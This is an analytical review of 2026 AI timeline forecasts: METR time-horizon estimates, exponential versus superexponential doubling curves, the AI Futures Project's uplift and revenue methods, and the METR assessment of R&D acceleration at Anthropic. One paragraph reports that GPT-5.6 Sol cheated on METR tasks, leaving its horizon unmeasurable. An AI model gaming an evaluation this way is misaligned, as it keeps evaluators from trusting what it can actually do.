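The 12-hour estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Fitting other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the estimated task lengths matter too, because the longest estimates are usually too high. Correcting for this might lower the leading 50% horizons by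 about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she thought her forecast now looked much too conservative.

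In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its page of current results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

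The November update by Kinniment, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues added much longer tasks. Its title describes AI abilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, some models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have time horizons of about a work week (40 hours), and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra had given a 20% chance to a 40-hour horizon. The models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement.

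### The April curves against the results

The table shows the 80% horizons that four curves predict, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and leaving out any research speedup from AI. The superexponential column uses the April forecast's middle values, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Superexponential | Measured |
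|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 minutes | 32 minutes | 39 minutes | 33 minutes | 26 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 45 minutes | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.6 hours | Just over 1 hour (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | Perhaps 4 to 8 hours |
| March 2028 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours | 9,900 hours | |

The last measured figure is a rough conversion from the 50% horizon of a work week. METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth of its 50% horizons in early 2025 and closer to a tenth for Opus 4.6. The three measurements come from three versions of the task set, so small differences between the measurements and the curves mean little.

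On these figures, METR's long-term trend, a doubling every 7 months, was right in August 2025 but is now clearly too slow. The April forecast's exponential curve fits best in November, and its superexponential curve is too high at all three dates, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. That is weak evidence against the superexponential curve, because the estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two or more. A slightly longer first doubling time would also lower the curve while keeping it superexponential.

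Some early comparisons used the graph on the scenario's website, which contained the coding error the team found later. When METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes in August 2025, a reply under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential model, because the graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year. The forecast's own middle values give about an hour and a quarter at the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April model that matches the scenario's speed, and at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph.

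### Why a faster pace looks like a shrinking doubling time

The 3.6-month exponential and the superexponential curve both reach a time horizon of 12 hours in November 2026. The superexponential curve completes 5.6 doublings in its first 20 months, an average of one every 3.6 months. Fitting a constant doubling time to those 20 months therefore gives about 3.6 months for either curve.

They differ in the pace within the period. After *t* months, the superexponential curve's current doubling time is

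$$4.5\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)\text{ months}$$

which is 4.5 months at the start and 2.5 after 20 months, while the other curve stays at 3.6 throughout. To see the difference, METR would have to measure the doubling time separately for the early and late parts of the period. Each part contains only about three doublings, and an error of a factor of two in one model's horizon is a whole doubling. Over the 20 months, the two curves are never more than about 30% apart.

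The curves diverge soon afterwards. By May 2027 the superexponential curve is about twice as high, at 73 hours compared with 37, and by March 2028 it is almost 40 times as high. But an 80% horizon of 37 hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps 200 hours or more, so the curves become easy to tell apart only at task lengths for which METR has so far had very few or no tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks like a gradual shortening. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* instead describes the same data as a single change of pace, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold since, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Like Kokotajlo, the post attributes the change to reinforcement learning, and it forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027.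 METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The choice of models and dates can affect the estimated doubling time more than superexponential growth does. METR estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 to early 2025, while Greenblatt estimated about six months for 2024 alone. That difference is larger than the superexponential curve's total drop in doubling time, from 4.5 months to 2.5.

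The statistical studies of 2026 don't test whether time horizons are growing exponentially or superexponentially. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with methods from educational testing, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and it predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. Their model doesn't include release dates, and they say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential trend. ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty in the task lengths affects the estimated doubling time, assuming a single doubling time throughout. That estimate could still change if METR's harder tasks went to stronger contractors, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for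 the data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, which may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024. It can't explain why horizons kept growing about as fast afterwards, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above 30 minutes in early 2025.

METR still fits an exponential. On its results page, it relies on the original paper's comparison of the exponential with straight lines and hyperbolas, and adds that nothing so far suggests the growth is levelling off. The comparison doesn't include a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and it predates all the models in the table above.

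### April 2026: a shorter doubling time

The AI Futures Project's first update of the year still relied on horizons. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by about as much. They had lowered their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo had lowered the required horizon from three years of work to one.

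A rough calculation of which change had the larger effect starts from GPT-5's 26-minute time horizon and uses the December model's middle value of 0.92 for *d*, the ratio of each doubling to the last.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 47 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 44 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 34 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 32 |

The shorter doubling time makes the date about a year earlier, and the lower threshold makes it earlier by another two or three months. New measurements therefore had a large influence on this revision, much more than in December, when they accounted for 0.6 years of a change of almost five. But the forecasters still assumed that growth would keep accelerating from the new pace. If growth is now exponential at a faster rate, and that rate already reflects whatever acceleration there was, assuming more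 acceleration makes the date too early.

### August 2026: extrapolating how much AI helps

By the summer, the forecasters wanted a method that avoided this argument. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different forecast dates.

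Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so AI's own contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals. (Lifland had meant the research speedup to grow this way in April 2025, before the bug.) If *U* is the uplift today, *A* the uplift at which coding counts as automated and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

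$$D\times\log_2\frac{A-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. AI's contribution is now 1 and has to reach 19. After four doublings, or 20 months, it is 16. The rest takes about another month:

$$5\times\log_2\frac{19}{1}=5\times 4.25\approx 21\text{ months}$$

Counting from the update in mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

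The evidence for today's uplift of 2 varies widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because a METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026 and got a geometric mean of 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

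The doubling time is also based mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview arrived ahead of the company's long-term trend, and the doubling time lengthens to about 3.5 months if the model is treated as having come out on schedule. Lifland and colleagues accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though a constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the level. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that the true figure is longer.

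The group based its threshold of 20 on its full model, which gives 32 in the median case. It expected the real figure to be a little lower, because AI can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people and the model doesn't account for this.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
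| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 | February 2028 |

The bottom row applies the April 2025 assumption to uplift, which moves the date by three months. The same 10% assumption moved the date by three years when applied to Lifland's horizons in April 2025. The effect is smaller for uplift because it accumulates over only about four remaining doublings, compared with sixteen for his horizon. The uplift threshold doesn't matter much either, since choosing between 20 and 32 changes the date by less than four months. Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement over the required horizon made a difference of 29 months on an exponential curve.

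The method does depend on the uplift today. The METR study and the Anthropic survey differ enough on uplift to give dates more than two and a half years apart, but people could in principle measure it now. I think disagreeing about uplift is a real improvement over disagreeing about the shape of a curve at horizons of several years, where there is nothing to measure.

METR has since tried a new way of measuring how much AI speeds up research. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others had reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure the total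 speedup from either. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.1 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them about twice as fast, and the gain over working without AI doubled more than three times between the two models. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast, the gain doubled fewer than one and a half times. The pilot also used only one task, and Opus 4.6 was already unusually good at optimising programs.

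In the full model, AI's contribution doubles faster as the share of coding tasks it can do approaches 100%, so uplift growth also becomes somewhat superexponential. The present uplift and its doubling time now determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs, whereas in December this estimate depended on horizons alone.

### Revenue, and how far three methods agree

The group added revenue as another way of setting that requirement. They fitted an exponential relationship between AI ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the leading AI developer's yearly revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold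 a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this growth to slow, so they used a current rate of five to seven times a year.

Each forecaster weights the results from uplift, revenue and horizons, with most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs before working out the results, and took the agreement as some reason for confidence. Lifland and colleagues caution in a note that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing them. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

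The three methods share a model as well as a forecaster. Each method has its own way of setting the effective compute an automated coder needs, but all three use the same model, with the same assumptions about research and computing power, to turn that requirement into a date. An error in the model or those assumptions would move all three dates together.

The August update made the medians slightly earlier. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, which the group had previously left unclear. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

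### How fast reality followed the scenario

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the scenario without a model, by grading its predictions for 2025 on pace. If a change took nine months in the scenario and actually took twelve, the pace was 75%. Overall, they put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75% as more data came in. In August they gave a range of roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

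Individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation fell behind the prediction. AI's help with research was also well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By late 2025, they estimated that AI was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the scenario's start.

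They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates assume the acceleration that is in dispute, since running the scenario at a constant 75% stretches its timeline by a third but keeps every acceleration in it. Slowed in the same way, the superexponential curve with the April settings still rises to infinity, in March 2030 instead of December 2028. A good grade for the scenario's first year and a half is little evidence about whether growth is superexponential, because the exponential and superexponential curves hadn't yet diverged.

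### November 2026: a speedup earlier than the model allowed

The forecast then changed abruptly for a reason unrelated to horizons. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusually deep access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74).

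Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger effect than a coding uplift of 1.7, because overall progress includes the part that waits for experiments and computing power, whereas coding uplift applies only to the engineers' work. The group estimated that this speedup put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In their August forecasts, fewer than 4% of runs had a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the three sets.

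All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is harder than an automated coder, since a company that had reached it would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on reaching it before 2029. The update lists several ways of getting a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
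|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated continue on trend | Late 2027 |
| The research speedup gained per point of AI ability keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

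None of the four simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizons. The top row doesn't assume accelerating growth either, because it holds the recent pace constant, though that pace is already above the historical one. The bottom row deserves less trust than its sophistication suggests. It relies on the small share of model runs that produced a result the model had considered very unlikely, and the date moves later if those runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, said there might be errors, and hadn't reached firm conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

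So by November the early date rested mainly on METR's report. Outsiders can check only part of that report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

The estimate could be wrong about the 80% share attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speedup from AI would fall from 1.7 to 1.4. Tadepalli's other objection concerns what comes after automated research. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028, but METR's report contains no evidence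 about whether automated research would lead to such AI quickly. Progress might have to wait for data from fields outside AI research.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson saw strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had thought, because AI is both better at it and improving faster than he had expected. He saw only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. Extra labour from AI had already sped up research considerably, which counts against the strictest version of the view that computing power limits research progress, but that limit could still appear later. Some of the recent speedup also came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.
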